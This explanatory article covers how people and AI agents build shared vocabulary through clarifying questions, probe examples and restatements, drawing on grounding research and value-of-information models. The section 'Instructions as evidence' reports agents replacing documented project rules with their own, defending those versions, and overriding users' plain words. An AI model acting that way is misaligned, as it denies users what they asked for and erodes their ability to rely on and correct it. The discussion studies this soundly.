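# Clarifying questions, examples and restatements: how people and AI agents build a shared language

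## What a shared language is and how people build one in conversation

A shared language between a person and an AI agent is the set of expressions that both use for the same things and that each can rely on the other to understand. An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that carries out tasks through actions such as moving files, sending messages or editing code. If the person and the agent understand a word differently, the agent may finish the task before either notices.

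A request is underspecified when it fits several readings that call for different actions. For example, a user might tell an agent to "archive the old reports". "Old" could mean more than a year old or replaced by a newer version. The two readings may well agree for most of the folder, since people tend to update older files. But they differ on a two-year-old budget that is still the latest version, and on a draft from last week that a second draft has already replaced.

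Before touching any files, the agent can ask a clarifying question, such as whether "old" means more than a year old or replaced by a newer version. It can also give the user a probe example, which is a concrete case to judge, such as whether a two-year-old budget should go into the archive even though nothing has replaced it. Or it can offer a restatement of what it took the request to mean: "I will archive every report that a newer version has replaced and leave the others where they are."

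Each move requires something different from the user. The question works best when it includes the meaning the user intended. The probe example spares the user from defining anything, but either answer leaves more than one meaning possible. A yes rules out "replaced by a newer version", but the age limit could still be one year or eighteen months. A no fits both "replaced by a newer version" and an age limit of three years. A correct restatement takes almost no effort to confirm, but a user who skims an incorrect one may miss the mistake. People make all of these moves with each other, mostly without noticing, and psychologists have spent decades studying how they do it.

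### The vocabulary problem

People agree on names much less often than they expect. Furnas and colleagues (1987), in *The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication*, studied the words people spontaneously chose for objects in five domains related to computer applications. In every domain, the probability that two people favoured the same term was below 0.20. A designer who names a command with the first word that comes to mind should therefore expect more than four in five new users to try a different one. Furnas and colleagues proposed giving each object a long list of aliases. They report that such lists can raise success rates three- to fivefold, in a passage Durusau quotes on a blog about indexing.

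Language models recognise most synonyms, which makes this version of the problem much less serious. The "old reports" case is the reverse, since one word could refer to two different things. A list of aliases doesn't help there, because the agent already recognises the word "old".

The psychologists Susan Brennan and Herbert Clark found the same variety in human conversation in their 1996 paper *Conceptual Pacts and Lexical Choice in Conversation*. People in different conversations had only a 10% chance of using the same term for a common object. Within a single conversation, though, the two partners soon overcame the vocabulary problem by talking, and settled on the same terms.

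### Common ground and grounding

Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, start from what partners already share. Common ground is their mutual knowledge, mutual beliefs and mutual assumptions. "Mutual" demands more than two people knowing the same thing. Clark and Bangerter (2004), in *Changing Ideas about Reference*, give the condition in a form that refers to itself. A proposition p is common ground for A and B when:

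(i) A and B have information that p and that i.

People can rely on a shared fact in conversation only if each knows that the other knows it. Suppose the user knows that the finance team reissues its reports every quarter, and the agent has read the same fact in a file. If the user doesn't know that the agent read the file, the user cannot count on the agent knowing this when choosing the word "old", and the agent cannot safely assume that the user did.

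Clark and Bangerter divide common ground by its origin. Communal common ground comes from belonging to the same communities, so two employees of one university can both speak of "the stadium". Personal common ground comes from what two people have seen or talked about together. In these terms, an agent that meets a new user starts with a lot of communal common ground but almost no personal common ground.

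Common ground lets listeners resolve phrases that would otherwise be ambiguous, and they ask for clarification when it isn't enough. Clark and Bangerter recount a field experiment that Clark and two colleagues published in 1983. A student stopped people on the Stanford campus, handed them a photograph showing four types of flowers, and asked how they would describe the colour of "this flower". When one flower stood out slightly, 55% of people answered straight away and the rest asked for clarification. When none stood out, only 15% answered straight away.

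The second photograph showed Ronald Reagan, then president, next to David Stockman, his budget director. When the student asked "You know who this man is, don't you?", 80% of people answered "Reagan" and nobody answered "Stockman". When the student asked instead whether they had any idea at all who "this man" was, 20% answered "Stockman" and nobody answered "Reagan". Everyone else asked for clarification. The photograph and the phrase "this man" were the same both times, so listeners were using the student's apparent assumption about how familiar the man was to work out who was meant. They also asked for clarification often, but asking was easy because the student was standing in front of them and could reply in a second.

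Grounding is how partners in a conversation establish that they have understood each other well enough for their current purpose. Clark and Brennan split it into two phases. In the presentation phase, one person puts forward an utterance. In the acceptance phase, the other gives evidence of having understood it. In their example, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", he says "yeah", and then she answers "no". On this account, Alan had not yet succeeded in asking his question when he first uttered it, because Barbara had not shown that she understood it.

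Silence is weak evidence that a listener has understood, so speakers look for positive signs, such as a nod, an "uh huh" or unbroken attention. The listener's next turn is often the most informative sign, because a fitting answer shows that they understood the question and an absurd one exposes the misunderstanding while it is still easy to fix. An agent's next turn may be an action. If a user says "archive the old reports" and the agent archives them, the user gets evidence of how it understood "old" only after the files have moved.

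How much evidence of understanding people need depends on their purpose. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, argue that partners aim for a mutual belief that the listener has understood "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". Clark and Brennan call this the grounding criterion. A listener sets it high when getting directions to the speaker's house and low when making small talk at a party. Misreading "old" matters little if the user can restore the files with one click, but a good deal if the archive deletes its contents after thirty days.

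Listeners sometimes accept a phrase before they understand it well enough. A speaker who says a phrase plainly and confidently presents it as adequate, and a listener who rejects it risks giving offence or looking slow. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs point out that this pressure leads listeners to tolerate gaps in their understanding, and even to feign understanding, in the hope that later talk will fill the gaps.

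The medium also affects the evidence people have that they understand each other. Brennan's *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers* describes two friends, Don and Michael, who arrange by email to meet at a restaurant. Neither can treat the plan as common ground just because one of them sent a message. If no reply comes, Don may phone. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs cite a 1985 study by Philip Cohen in which one person instructed another in assembling a water pump, by telephone or by typed messages. On the telephone, instructors more often asked their partners to confirm that they had identified a part before going on. Many people type to AI agents, and typing seems to reduce the small checks that are easy to make in speech.

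All this checking can save effort overall. Under Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's principle of least collaborative effort, partners try to minimise the total work that both of them do, from the moment one starts a contribution until both accept it. This principle replaces the older idea that speakers minimise their own effort by finding the shortest phrase that will do. A rough phrase plus a quick correction can take less work in total than a perfect phrase. The speaker may also be short of time, or may not know what the listener will understand, in which case no amount of care beforehand would produce the right words. It is therefore sensible to say "archive the old reports" to a partner who will speak up when the phrase is unclear, but risky to say it to one who never does.

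### The tangram experiment

The best-known evidence for this account comes from an experiment in which Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs had pairs of students talk about tangrams, which are abstract silhouettes made from seven simple shapes and have no agreed names. The two students sat on either side of an opaque screen, each with cards showing the same 12 tangrams. One student, the director, had the cards in a target order. The other, the matcher, had to put theirs in the same order, and the two could talk as much as they liked. Each of the eight pairs did this six times, with a new order each time, in a session of about 25 minutes.

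One director first described a figure as "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front". On the second trial, the director said "the person ice skating that has two arms?", with a rising tone inviting the matcher to object. By the sixth, the director said only "the ice skater". Descriptions also got shorter on average.

| Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, per figure | Trial 1 | Trial 6 |
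|---|---|---|
| Words the director used | 41 | 8 |
| Turns the director took | 3.7 | about 1 |
| Placements that needed only a simple reference and an "okay" | 18% | 84% |
| Placements where the matcher asked for more description | 36% | 3% |
| Placements where the matcher added a detail and asked for confirmation | 37% | 2% |
| Placements where the matcher proposed a different description | 10% | 0% |

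Pairs put only 2% of the figures in the wrong place. The lower rows of the table show where much of the early effort went. A matcher who repeated "Putting a shoe on?" was asking a short clarifying question. One who said "Okay, kind of standing up?" was doing something close to restating, giving an interpretation that the director could confirm or correct. Sometimes the director adopted the matcher's wording. One director struggled through a description of a person carrying something that looked like an upside-down hat. The matcher offered "The guy that's pointing to the left again?", and the director used that phrase on the next trial.

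The falling number of cards within a trial only partly explains why descriptions got shorter. As the pair work through the 12 cards, fewer candidates remain, so each description has less to rule out, and the last figure hardly needs a description at all. If this were the only cause, descriptions would shorten at the same rate on every trial, because the array shrinks in the same way each time. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs found that directors dropped 4.6 words per position on trial 1, 1.0 on trial 2 and 0.4 on trial 6. By the end they had a settled name for each figure and used it however many other cards remained.

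The experiment was small, and its participants were undergraduates at one university who wanted every card in the right place. The figures were also deliberately strange. In a pilot with pictures of common animals, many directors said "the zebra" and "the bear" from the start. So the long first trial shows what happens when communal common ground supplies no ready name. An office word like "old" is somewhere between a common animal and a tangram, but it may cause more trouble than a tangram because neither partner can tell from the word that they need to agree on what it means.

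### Pacts, conventions and repeated words

"The ice skater" is an example of what Brennan and Clark later called a conceptual pact, which Ibarra and Tanenhaus (2016) summarise as a temporary agreement on how to conceptualise an object. A speaker who uses a term proposes a way of looking at the object, and the partner may or may not accept it.

Brennan and Clark had pairs match pictures of everyday objects. When the set contained several kinds of shoe, "shoe" was ambiguous, so directors said something like "loafer". They often kept saying "loafer" after the other shoes were removed, even though "shoe" would then have been enough. A theory in which speakers choose the shortest sufficient term cannot explain this, because the choice also depends on the history of the conversation. Directors were also more likely to keep the old term with the partner they had agreed it with than with somebody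 new.

A convention holds across a community. Following the philosopher David Lewis, Clark and Bangerter define a convention as a partly arbitrary regularity in behaviour that is common ground in a community and that its members use to solve a recurring coordination problem. English speakers, for example, need a way to refer to domesticated canines, and they use the word "dog". A stranger who speaks English can rely on "dog" but not on "the ice skater". If the user and the agent agree that "old" means "replaced by a newer version", they have a pact. It would become a convention if the whole finance team used the word that way and took it for granted that colleagues did too.

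People can repeat a word without having agreed on it. They may converge partly because a word they have just heard comes to mind more easily. *Interaction in dialogue* (Catchpole, 2006) contrasts Clark's account with a more mechanistic model by Martin Pickering and Simon Garrod, which gives a large role to priming, roughly the automatic imitation of oneself or one's partner. Both accounts predict that partners will end up using the same words, so we can't choose between them by counting shared words.

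An experiment on broken pacts separates them better. In *When conceptual pacts are broken*, participants first settled on terms for objects with one speaker. Then either that speaker or a new one used a different term for the same object. The new term slowed listeners down more when it came from the original speaker, perhaps because they wondered why their partner had dropped the old one. But listeners responded to the old terms equally fast from either speaker, as one would expect if familiarity alone were enough. Ordinary memory therefore probably explains a good part of convergence, with the partner mattering most when someone drops an agreed term.

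Ibarra and Tanenhaus also found little evidence that partners keep using the names from a pact once the goals of the task or the information they need have changed. A user who agreed on one sense of "old" while tidying reports may mean something else by it a week later when sorting contracts.

Partners can understand each other without agreeing on a word. One pair in the tangram experiment never agreed on how to see a certain figure, but when the director called it "your monk and my machine-gun", both knew which card that was. A shared phrase can also hide a misunderstanding, as when an agent repeats "the old reports" in every message while sorting by date, though the user means old versions. Studies in which people and models play reference games, where one partner describes an item for the other to pick out, therefore need to measure correct choices as well as matching words.

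### Being able to answer back

Michael Schober and Clark tested how well people understand a conversation they can hear but not join. In their 1989 paper *Understanding by Addressees and Overhearers*, a director and a matcher arranged tangrams while other people listened and tried to arrange the same figures. The overhearers were less accurate than the matchers. *It Couldn't Help But Overhear* (2024) summarizes the usual interpretation, which is that the people in a conversation actively build their understanding together, while overhearers passively receive the result.

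The result shows that hearing the right words is not enough, but it is weaker evidence about why. Matchers could ask questions and overhearers could not. But the director also chose words for the matcher and moved on when the matcher was ready, even if an overhearer was still puzzling over the last figure. Catchpole proposes separating these explanations by comparing addressees and overhearers of a monologue, where neither can reply. If addressees still do better, the advantage may come more from their role in the conversation than from anything they do in it.

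In Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992), directors worked first with one matcher and then with a new partner. Some of the new partners had been silent side participants in the first round, and directors used short references with them from the start. Others had only heard the talk, and directors treated them much like newcomers. Neither group had spoken in the first round, but directors could assume they had more in common with the side participants. This is evidence about how speakers choose their words, but it doesn't show how well a silent partner understands them.

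Clark and Krych (2004) ran a stronger test of feedback, in which directors instructed builders in assembling Lego models. Some directors could see the builder's workspace, some could not, and others recorded their instructions on tape. Pairs were much slower when the director could not see the workspace, and builders made many more errors when they worked from a tape. When directors could see the blocks, builders held one up or hovered it over a spot, and directors changed their sentences midway in response. The tape removes both the builder's chance to ask and the director's chance to notice trouble, so we cannot attribute the extra errors to missing questions alone. A builder working from a tape is still a fair model of an agent that receives one message and carries it out without replying.

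Feedback affects the speaker's words as well as the listener's accuracy. Galati and Brennan (2010) note that speakers shorten repeated descriptions much less when they talk to a silent listener or a tape recorder. With a responsive partner, speakers stop using hedges such as "sort of" once the two have settled on a description.

Even people who only listen to a conversation can benefit from the replies in it. Jean Fox Tree found in 1999 that overhearers identified tangrams more accurately after listening to a dialogue than after a monologue, and Catchpole replicated and extended the study. A second speaker may describe the figure differently, so an overhearer who can't see it as a chicken may recognize it as an ice skater. None of these experiments measures the value of a single question, which may also interrupt a partner over something the listener would have got right anyway.

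*It Couldn't Help But Overhear* applies the distinction between addressees and overhearers to dialogue models. Models that learn from recorded conversations between other people learn as overhearers, because they take no part in those conversations. An agent in use is an addressee, and the user can answer its questions.

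## Clarifying questions and when one is worth asking

An agent that can ask the user questions has to decide which ones are worth the user's time. The answers to many sensible-sounding questions would not change what the agent does. Some questions help finish the current task and also leave the user and the agent with a word they both understand.

### What counts as a clarifying question

Researchers often use the term "clarifying question" broadly. *Learning to Ask Good Questions* (Rao and Daumé, 2018) defines a clarification question as one that asks for information missing from the context. The survey *Conversational Information Seeking* (2022) includes questions that resolve ambiguity, prevent errors or clarify requests in general. Almost any question an agent asks during a task would count under these definitions.

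*A recipe for annotating grounded clarifications* (Benotti and Blackburn, 2021) offers a stricter test. It starts from Gabsdil's earlier proposal that a clarification cannot follow an "ok". In one example, a sergeant reports an accident and the lieutenant asks "Who is hurt?" The lieutenant could have said "Ok. Who is hurt?", so this is a follow-up from someone who has understood the report and wants to know more. In another, Lara says there are only two people in the class, and Matthew replies "Two people?" An "ok" before that would sound odd, because Matthew has not yet accepted what Lara said.

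But people also say "ok" when they have only heard something. Benotti and Blackburn therefore use four steps from Clark: the listener attends to the speaker, hears the words, recognises what the speaker means, and takes up what the speaker proposes. Each step requires the ones before it. "Ok, I did it" is evidence that the listener has reached the last step, so it sounds strange if they then ask what the instruction meant.

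The same test works for agents. Once an agent has archived the right reports, it makes little sense for it to ask "By 'old', do you mean more than a year old?", so that is a clarifying question. "Should I compress them too?" still makes sense, so it is a follow-up. The difference matters when counting questions, because a combined total would be a poor measure of how often the agent needed help with a request. In *Conversational Interaction for LLM-Based Clinical Text-to-SQL* (2026), a study of healthcare professionals querying a database, annotators coded the two separately and counted 42 clarification exchanges and 249 suggestions from the agent about what to ask next.

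A request for permission also comes before the action, so it passes Benotti and Blackburn's test, but it has a different purpose. An agent that asks "May I move these 340 files?" has settled on one plan and needs the authority to carry it out, whereas the answer to a clarifying question decides between plans. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, tested agents on deliberately incomplete tasks and counted any explicit request for information or permission as clarification. The two do overlap in practice, since a user who sees the list of 340 files may refuse because the list is wrong, which reveals a misunderstanding.

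A confirmation restates one reading and asks whether it is right, as in "You want me to archive only the reports that a newer version has replaced?" Grammar is at best a rough guide to whether a question is a confirmation or an open query. In the dialogues analyzed in *How Should Agents Ask Questions For Situated Learning?* (2021), yes/no questions and questions offering alternatives tended to be confirmations, while questions with words like "what" or "which" tended to be open queries. Benotti and Blackburn cite corpus work in which clarification requests most often took the form of statements.

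### Meanings and missing facts

A clarifying question adds to the shared language when its answer explains what a word means. Once the user has answered "What do you mean by 'old'?", the agent can understand the word again next month. The answer to "Which folder?" gets the reports to the right place but doesn't change how the agent understands any word.

Benchmark designers make a similar distinction in slightly different terms. In *LHAW* (2026), which tests agents on long tasks, an "ambiguous" request has several valid readings, each leading to a different but potentially complete result. An "underspecified" request lacks information the agent needs. Both kinds are underspecified in the broader sense of the word, because both leave the agent with several possible actions.

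Huang, Li and colleagues took a set of tasks and made two versions of each, one with an ambiguous goal and one with a missing goal. For a task that asks for the number of lines in a file, the ambiguous version asks for a suitable summary, and the version with a missing goal identifies the file but not what to produce. No agent received a reply to its questions, but the researchers estimated how much success would rise if every agent that asked something had received the complete task. The gain was 24.1 percentage points for missing goals and 6.6 for ambiguous ones. Because the estimate only changes the runs in which an agent asked, it depends on how readily agents ask as well as how useful an answer would be. The larger gain therefore doesn't establish that missing information matters more.

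Questions about meaning are easy to tell apart from questions about fact when the word is "old", but harder with other expressions. A practical test is whether the answer would help the agent understand the same expression in a different request.

Benotti and Blackburn reproduce a conversation in which George mentions a piece of spunyarn. The listener says "Spunyarn?", and George, thinking the listener wants to check the word, replies "Spunyarn, yes". The listener has to ask again, "What's spunyarn?", and learns that it is a kind of tarred rope. The second question is plainly about meaning, and both of them can use the word from then on.

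A clarifying question doesn't always add to the shared vocabulary. Benotti and Blackburn argue that "Do I take the stairs up or down?" is as much a clarification as "The red or the blue jacket?", although many researchers would treat it as an ordinary question. It passes Benotti and Blackburn's test because nobody asks it after climbing the stairs. But the answer applies only to one staircase on one walk and doesn't change what "take the stairs" means.

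An agent might ask "Which folder?" because the user left out a fact, as in "archive the old reports", or because the user used a phrase the agent doesn't understand, as in "put them in the usual folder". In the second case, the agent learns from the answer what "the usual folder" refers to, and the user can rely on that phrase next time.

Missing words are even harder to handle. The taxonomy in *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) separates expressions that lack an expected component from words with several senses or referents, but a missing component also leaves the meaning open. "The championship", for example, needs at least a sport and a country. If a user always means the same league, the phrase works as a private name for it, and the agent needs to ask only once. A user who follows several leagues leaves out a different fact each time, so the agent cannot rely on an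 earlier answer. The agent cannot tell from a single request which kind of user it is dealing with.

*Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) compares people and language models in a task where one partner tells the other how to build with blocks. People rarely asked about linguistic ambiguity itself, while models sometimes did, for example by asking in which plane to mirror the blocks. So much of a shared vocabulary probably comes from questions about what to do next, provided both partners notice which word the answer explains.

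### Two ways to measure a question

Suppose the agent has read that the finance team reissues its reports every quarter. It gives a probability of 0.7 to "old" meaning "replaced by a newer version" and 0.3 to it meaning "more than a year old". There are two standard ways to measure how much a question would help the agent.

Expected information gain is the expected fall in the agent's uncertainty. The idea goes back to a 1956 paper by Lindley. For a question q,

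EIG(q) = H(b) − Σ p(y) × H(b_y)

where b stands for the agent's current probabilities, y for a possible answer, p(y) for the chance of getting that answer, and b_y for the agent's probabilities after hearing it. H is entropy, the sum of −p × log₂ p over the possible meanings, which measures uncertainty in bits. Two equally likely meanings give 1 bit. Probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 give 0.88 bits, and a reliable answer about "old" removes all of it.

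Value of information measures how much better the agent can expect to act. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), which is mainly about the timing of questions, traces the idea to Lindley and to a 1966 paper by Howard. It is the best expected payoff after the answer, minus the best expected payoff now, minus the cost of asking:

VoI(q) = Σ p(y) × V(b_y) − V(b) − c

V(b) is the expected payoff of the best action available to an agent with probabilities b, and c is the cost. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, use this rule to decide whether an agent asks at all. The agent works out the figure for each candidate question, asks the best one if its value is positive, and otherwise acts. (They keep the name "value of information" for the figure before the cost and call the rest "net".)

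Leaving aside the burden of asking, the value of a question is never negative, because an agent can always ignore the answer and do what it would have done anyway. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, assuming that the agent has the same actions available before and after asking. The value is positive only if at least one possible answer would change the agent's action.

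Rao and Daumé made early use of this idea to rank clarification questions. They collected about 77,000 posts from three StackExchange help forums, each with a clarifying question from another user and the answer to it. Their model scored a candidate question by the usefulness of each possible answer, weighted by how likely that answer was. In their main example, somebody asks for help with environment variables on Ubuntu. "What version of Ubuntu do you have?" is a good question. Asking for the make of the wifi card is less useful because the answer is unlikely to matter. A question that names one exact version and kernel is too specific, since the helper would learn little from a "no".

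Their formula subtracts neither the value of answering right away nor the effort of asking. This doesn't affect the ranking if every question takes the same effort, because the same amount would come off every score. But a helper can't use the formula to decide when to stop asking and answer the post. Their "usefulness" is also a learned estimate of how complete the post would be, which is only a proxy for whether the poster's problem gets solved. And there may not be a single best question. When pairs of experts each picked the best of ten questions, their agreement was only 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They agreed much more often that the other's choice was acceptable.

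The two measures can rank questions differently. Suppose the agent also gives even odds that the user counts slide decks as reports. Asking about slide decks has an expected information gain of 1 bit, against 0.88 for asking about "old", so an agent that chooses questions by information gain asks about slide decks first. But if the folder contains no slide decks, the answer cannot affect which files move, and the question has no value for this request.

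*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that plans a blend of ingredients for a sweet factory, using records in which two prices are out of date. The true price of glucose syrup cuts the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the best blend stays the same, so the factory loses that money whether or not the agent asks. The agent should ask about the price of maltose instead, because the true price changes which blend is best.

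One study used 43 planning tasks with hidden facts that change the best plan and similar-sounding "twins" that don't. Before their first plan, the three models that regularly asked questions learned 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of the twins. On the larger tasks the difference disappeared, and GPT-6.1 Sol learned only 37% of the facts that mattered despite asking roughly 11 questions per task. The models were evidently asking about things that sounded important, whether or not they affected the plan. The user was a simulation based on 79 sessions with real people, so the exact percentages may not carry over to real users, but the comparison between the two kinds of fact is fair because both came from the same simulated user.

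The value of a fact also depends on what else the agent knows. In one of these tasks, two vehicles drive passengers around a town. An unstated 25-minute limit on rides makes no difference to an agent that knows only the records, but it matters once the agent knows the other hidden facts. A deadline for one vehicle matters to an agent that knows only the records, but not to one that knows the other hidden facts. A method that looks only one question ahead can miss questions that are useful in combination. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their own method.

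Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that information gain is a special case of value of information, in which the only payoff is being sure of what the user means. They also compared the two on ambiguous factual questions with a simulated user, where the main benefit of using value of information was fewer questions. With a small Llama model, the agent that used value of information scored 0.55 for correctness after 5.6 questions, while the one that used information gain asked up to 9 and stayed below 0.54. When the simulated user could also correct wrong answers, information gain had a slightly higher best score, 0.58 against 0.57, but needed nearly twice as many questions and corrections to reach it.

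### The "old reports" example

The calculation for "archive the old reports" also needs a value for each outcome. Suppose archiving the right files is worth 10 to the user, and archiving the wrong ones is worth −20 because the archive deletes its contents after thirty days.

If the agent acts now on the likelier reading, the expected payoff is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) = 1. This is slightly better than doing nothing, which is worth 0, and much better than acting on the less likely reading. After a reliable answer, the agent always archives the right files, which is worth 10. The question is therefore worth up to 9, before subtracting the time and effort of asking it.

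Now suppose the user can restore the files with one click, so a mistake is worth only −1. Acting now has an expected payoff of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−1) = 6.7, and the question is worth 3.3. The agent is as uncertain as before, so the information gain is still 0.88 bits.

Suppose that interrupting the user costs 5.

| | Mistake costs a lot (−20) | Mistake is easily undone (−1) |
|---|---|---|
| Acting now | 1 | 6.7 |
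| Acting after a reliable answer | 10 | 10 |
| Value of the answer before cost | 9 | 3.3 |
| After a cost of 5, used once | 4 | −1.7 |
| After a cost of 5, used twice | 13 | 1.6 |

When mistakes are easy to undo, the question isn't worth asking for a single request. But if the agent remembers the answer and the user later makes a similar request, the answer is worth 3.3 each time, or 6.6 in total, while the 5 for asking is counted only once. Answers about missing facts can rarely be reused this way, so it is useful to distinguish them from answers about what the user means.

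In cases like this one, the value of a reliable answer is the chance that the agent would have been wrong, multiplied by the difference in payoff between a right action and a wrong one. Here that is 0.3 × 30 or 0.3 × 11. With a penalty of 5 for asking and an answer used only once, the agent should ask whenever it is less than about 83% sure if the penalty for a mistake is 20, but only when it is less than about 55% sure if that penalty is 1. This helps explain why Dong and colleagues find that rules such as "ask when confidence falls below a threshold" need retuning for each task. In one of their tests, naming an animal correctly earned 1 point and diagnosing a disease earned 10. Across their tests, deciding by value of information matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

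The numbers depend on several assumptions. The most important for the two-use case is that the agent can learn what "old" means only by asking. Suppose instead that the user notices and corrects any mistake, and that the −1 includes the effort of doing so. An agent that acts straight away then expects 6.7 on the first request and 10 on the second, or 16.7 in total. Asking first gives 20 − 5 = 15, so the agent should act without asking. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found the same pattern in their experiments, where their agent asked less when the simulated user could correct mistakes easily.

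The agent may learn less than this from real corrections. In Tang and colleagues' sessions with people, 43% of replies to a wrong plan did not include the fact needed to correct it. "That's wrong" is enough when there are only two possible readings, because the agent can switch to the other. If there are three, it has to guess again or ask.

The example also assumes the user gives a reliable answer. If the answer were wrong one time in ten, following it would be worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7, and the question's value in the high-stakes case would drop from 9 to 6. If the user doesn't know the answer, the question is worthless. *Asking What Matters* (2026) makes a similar point about software tasks, where a good question has to be relevant to the task and answerable by the user. Asking more questions there often didn't improve performance and sometimes made it worse.

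The second use works only if "old" means the same thing both times and the two requests have similar stakes. The same meaning is plausible for next month's reports but doubtful for contracts, given the evidence that people drop agreed names when the task changes.

The hardest assumption to check is that the agent has the right probabilities. If the agent were 99% sure of one reading, the same formula would value the question at 0.3, even with a penalty of 20 for a mistake. If it had never considered the other reading, the value would be zero, and it would archive the wrong files without asking, even though the calculation looked fine. Models do seem to err in this direction. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models problems with a known number of missing facts. On logic problems that lacked two facts, models underestimated the number about four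 times as often as they overestimated it. Calculating the value of information is a good way to choose between doubts the agent already has, but it doesn't reveal doubts the agent has missed.

### Instructions as evidence

These calculations treat the user's request as evidence of what the user wants. On a more literal view, the request is the goal, and the agent's job is to carry it out as written.

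Assistance games, a 2016 framework that Nguyen-Hien and colleagues build on, formalize the evidence view. The user and the agent share a payoff, but only the user knows what it depends on. The agent starts with a probability for each thing the user might want. It multiplies each probability by the chance that a user who wanted that thing would have worded the request that way, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The agent can use other evidence, such as the contents of the folder, in the same way.

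Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, argue for this view in software and research tasks. In their running example, payments in an online shop keep timing out, and the user asks for a module that retries them. The logs show that the charge has usually gone through and only the response was lost. An agent that follows the instruction to the letter will charge customers twice, which the user doesn't want.

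Researchers looked at 100 recorded sessions between users and coding agents and found that 56% of the first instructions left out something the project turned out to need. An agent could have inferred 52% of the useful later requirements from the project itself. The researchers then built 64 tasks with incomplete instructions and ran the same models under two prompts. One told the agent to treat the instruction as complete, and the other told it to treat the instruction as evidence, inspect the project and ask when necessary. On the first submission, the eight strongest models satisfied 16 to 34 percentage points more of the requirements under the second prompt.

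This is good evidence that inference helps when there is something to infer from. Every missing requirement in these tasks can be found in the project, and the literal prompt tells the agent not to look for it. But the meaning of "old" may not be written down anywhere. An agent that has searched the folder and still has two readings should weigh the benefits of asking against the drawbacks.

The main worry about the evidence view is that agents will override plain words. Suppose the user says "archive every report more than a year old", and the agent, which knows about the quarterly reissues, decides that the user really wants to archive only the reports that have been replaced. The user was as clear as anyone could reasonably be and still didn't get what they asked for. If this happens often, the user can no longer rely on any expression, and a shared language depends on that reliance.

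A defender can reply that plain words are very strong evidence. Suppose that before reading the request, the agent thinks there is a 70% chance the user wants the replaced reports, as in the earlier example. Suppose also that only 1 in 100 users who wanted those would say "more than a year old", while half of the users who wanted the year-old ones would say it. The request then lowers the 70% to about 4%, and the agent should do as it was told.

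This reply depends heavily on the "1 in 100", though. If the agent thinks that users speak loosely and puts the figure at 1 in 5, the same sentence leaves the probability at about 48%. The user cannot see this number and has no obvious way to speak more plainly. So an agent that follows the mathematics can respect clear instructions, but won't necessarily do so.

The audit by Liu and colleagues suggests that the worry is realistic. In 25 of the 100 failed attempts they examined under the evidence prompt, the agent replaced a documented project rule with its own and defended its version through later submissions. Overriding a project's documents is not quite the same as overriding the user's words, but the habit is similar. In 10 other attempts, the agent made the opposite mistake and followed a user's false belief although the records contradicted it. As a compromise, an agent could reasonably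 use background evidence freely to choose between readings that the user's words allow, and ask before departing from what they plainly say. In the payment example, one sentence about the double charges would probably be enough.

### Open questions and lists of options

An agent can ask an open question, such as "What do you mean by 'old'?", or it can offer a list of answers, such as "more than a year old" and "replaced by a newer version". Choosing from a list is quick, and the choice is easy to interpret. A list also makes the calculations above manageable, because the agent only has to work out what it would do after each of a handful of answers. Dong and colleagues limit their agent to yes/no and multiple-choice questions for this reason.

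But a list contains only the meanings that the agent has thought of. If the user means "from before the merger", neither option fits, and a hurried user may pick the closest one. An open question can bring out a meaning that the agent had given no probability, which is the case where the value calculation fails. The reply may need interpreting too, though, as when a user explains "old" as "the outdated ones".

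An open question can draw out a lot of information from a forthcoming partner. Tang and colleagues had to rule out "any other constraints?" in their tasks because the person holding the hidden facts could have answered with all of them at once, so their simulated user replies only to questions about particular objects. Real users can answer open questions, but they may not think of everything when asked. In the sessions with people, replies were short and revealed about 1.4 facts each.

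*Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (Ma, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison. It tested two ways for agents to get missing information from a simulated user, asking a free-text question and generating a web form for the user to fill in. Some agents had only one of these options, and others could choose between them at each turn. The tasks covered software repair, travel planning, customer service and web browsing, in 14 pairings of an agent with a simulated user.

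Ma and colleagues report that free text beat forms on task completion in 9 of the 14 pairings, although their results table shows 11, with one tie. Forms did better on the interaction itself. They scored best on fitting the user's preferred way of communicating in 10 pairings, and in 8 on a measure that rewards getting information with few questions and little disclosure of sensitive details.

The case for giving agents both channels is weaker than it first appears. Ma and colleagues report that the combination had the highest task success in 8 pairings, but their table shows it winning outright in only 6 and tying in one. Several of the margins are also tiny, such as 0.140 against 0.135 in software repair. An agent with both channels may also pick the wrong one.

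These results are only indirect evidence about lists. A form can hold many fields at once, unlike a short question with two options. The users were also simulated, and simulated users tend to write longer replies than people do, which may make free text look more effective than it would be with people. For a word like "old", a short list with room for another answer seems the safest choice, because it is easy to answer and still lets the user say that the agent has misunderstood. Ma and colleagues did not test that format separately.

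## How often AI agents ask and what changes it

AI assistants have usually answered ambiguous requests without asking for clarification. Most of the evidence comes from models that developers have since replaced, and some newer models ask much more often.

### Chat logs

*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) counted grounding moves in three sets of English conversations. In WildChat and Bing Chat, real users talked to assistants that ran on OpenAI models. In MultiWOZ, a person played the assistant. The researchers had a language model label each turn and checked its labels against a small sample they had labelled by hand.

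The AI assistants clarified in 2% of their turns and their users in 6% of theirs. Shaikh and colleagues conclude that language models are a third as likely as humans to start a clarification. But assistants and users have different jobs in a conversation, and the people who played the assistant in the MultiWOZ dataset also clarified in only 2% of their turns. The low rate alone is therefore not evidence that the models asked too little.

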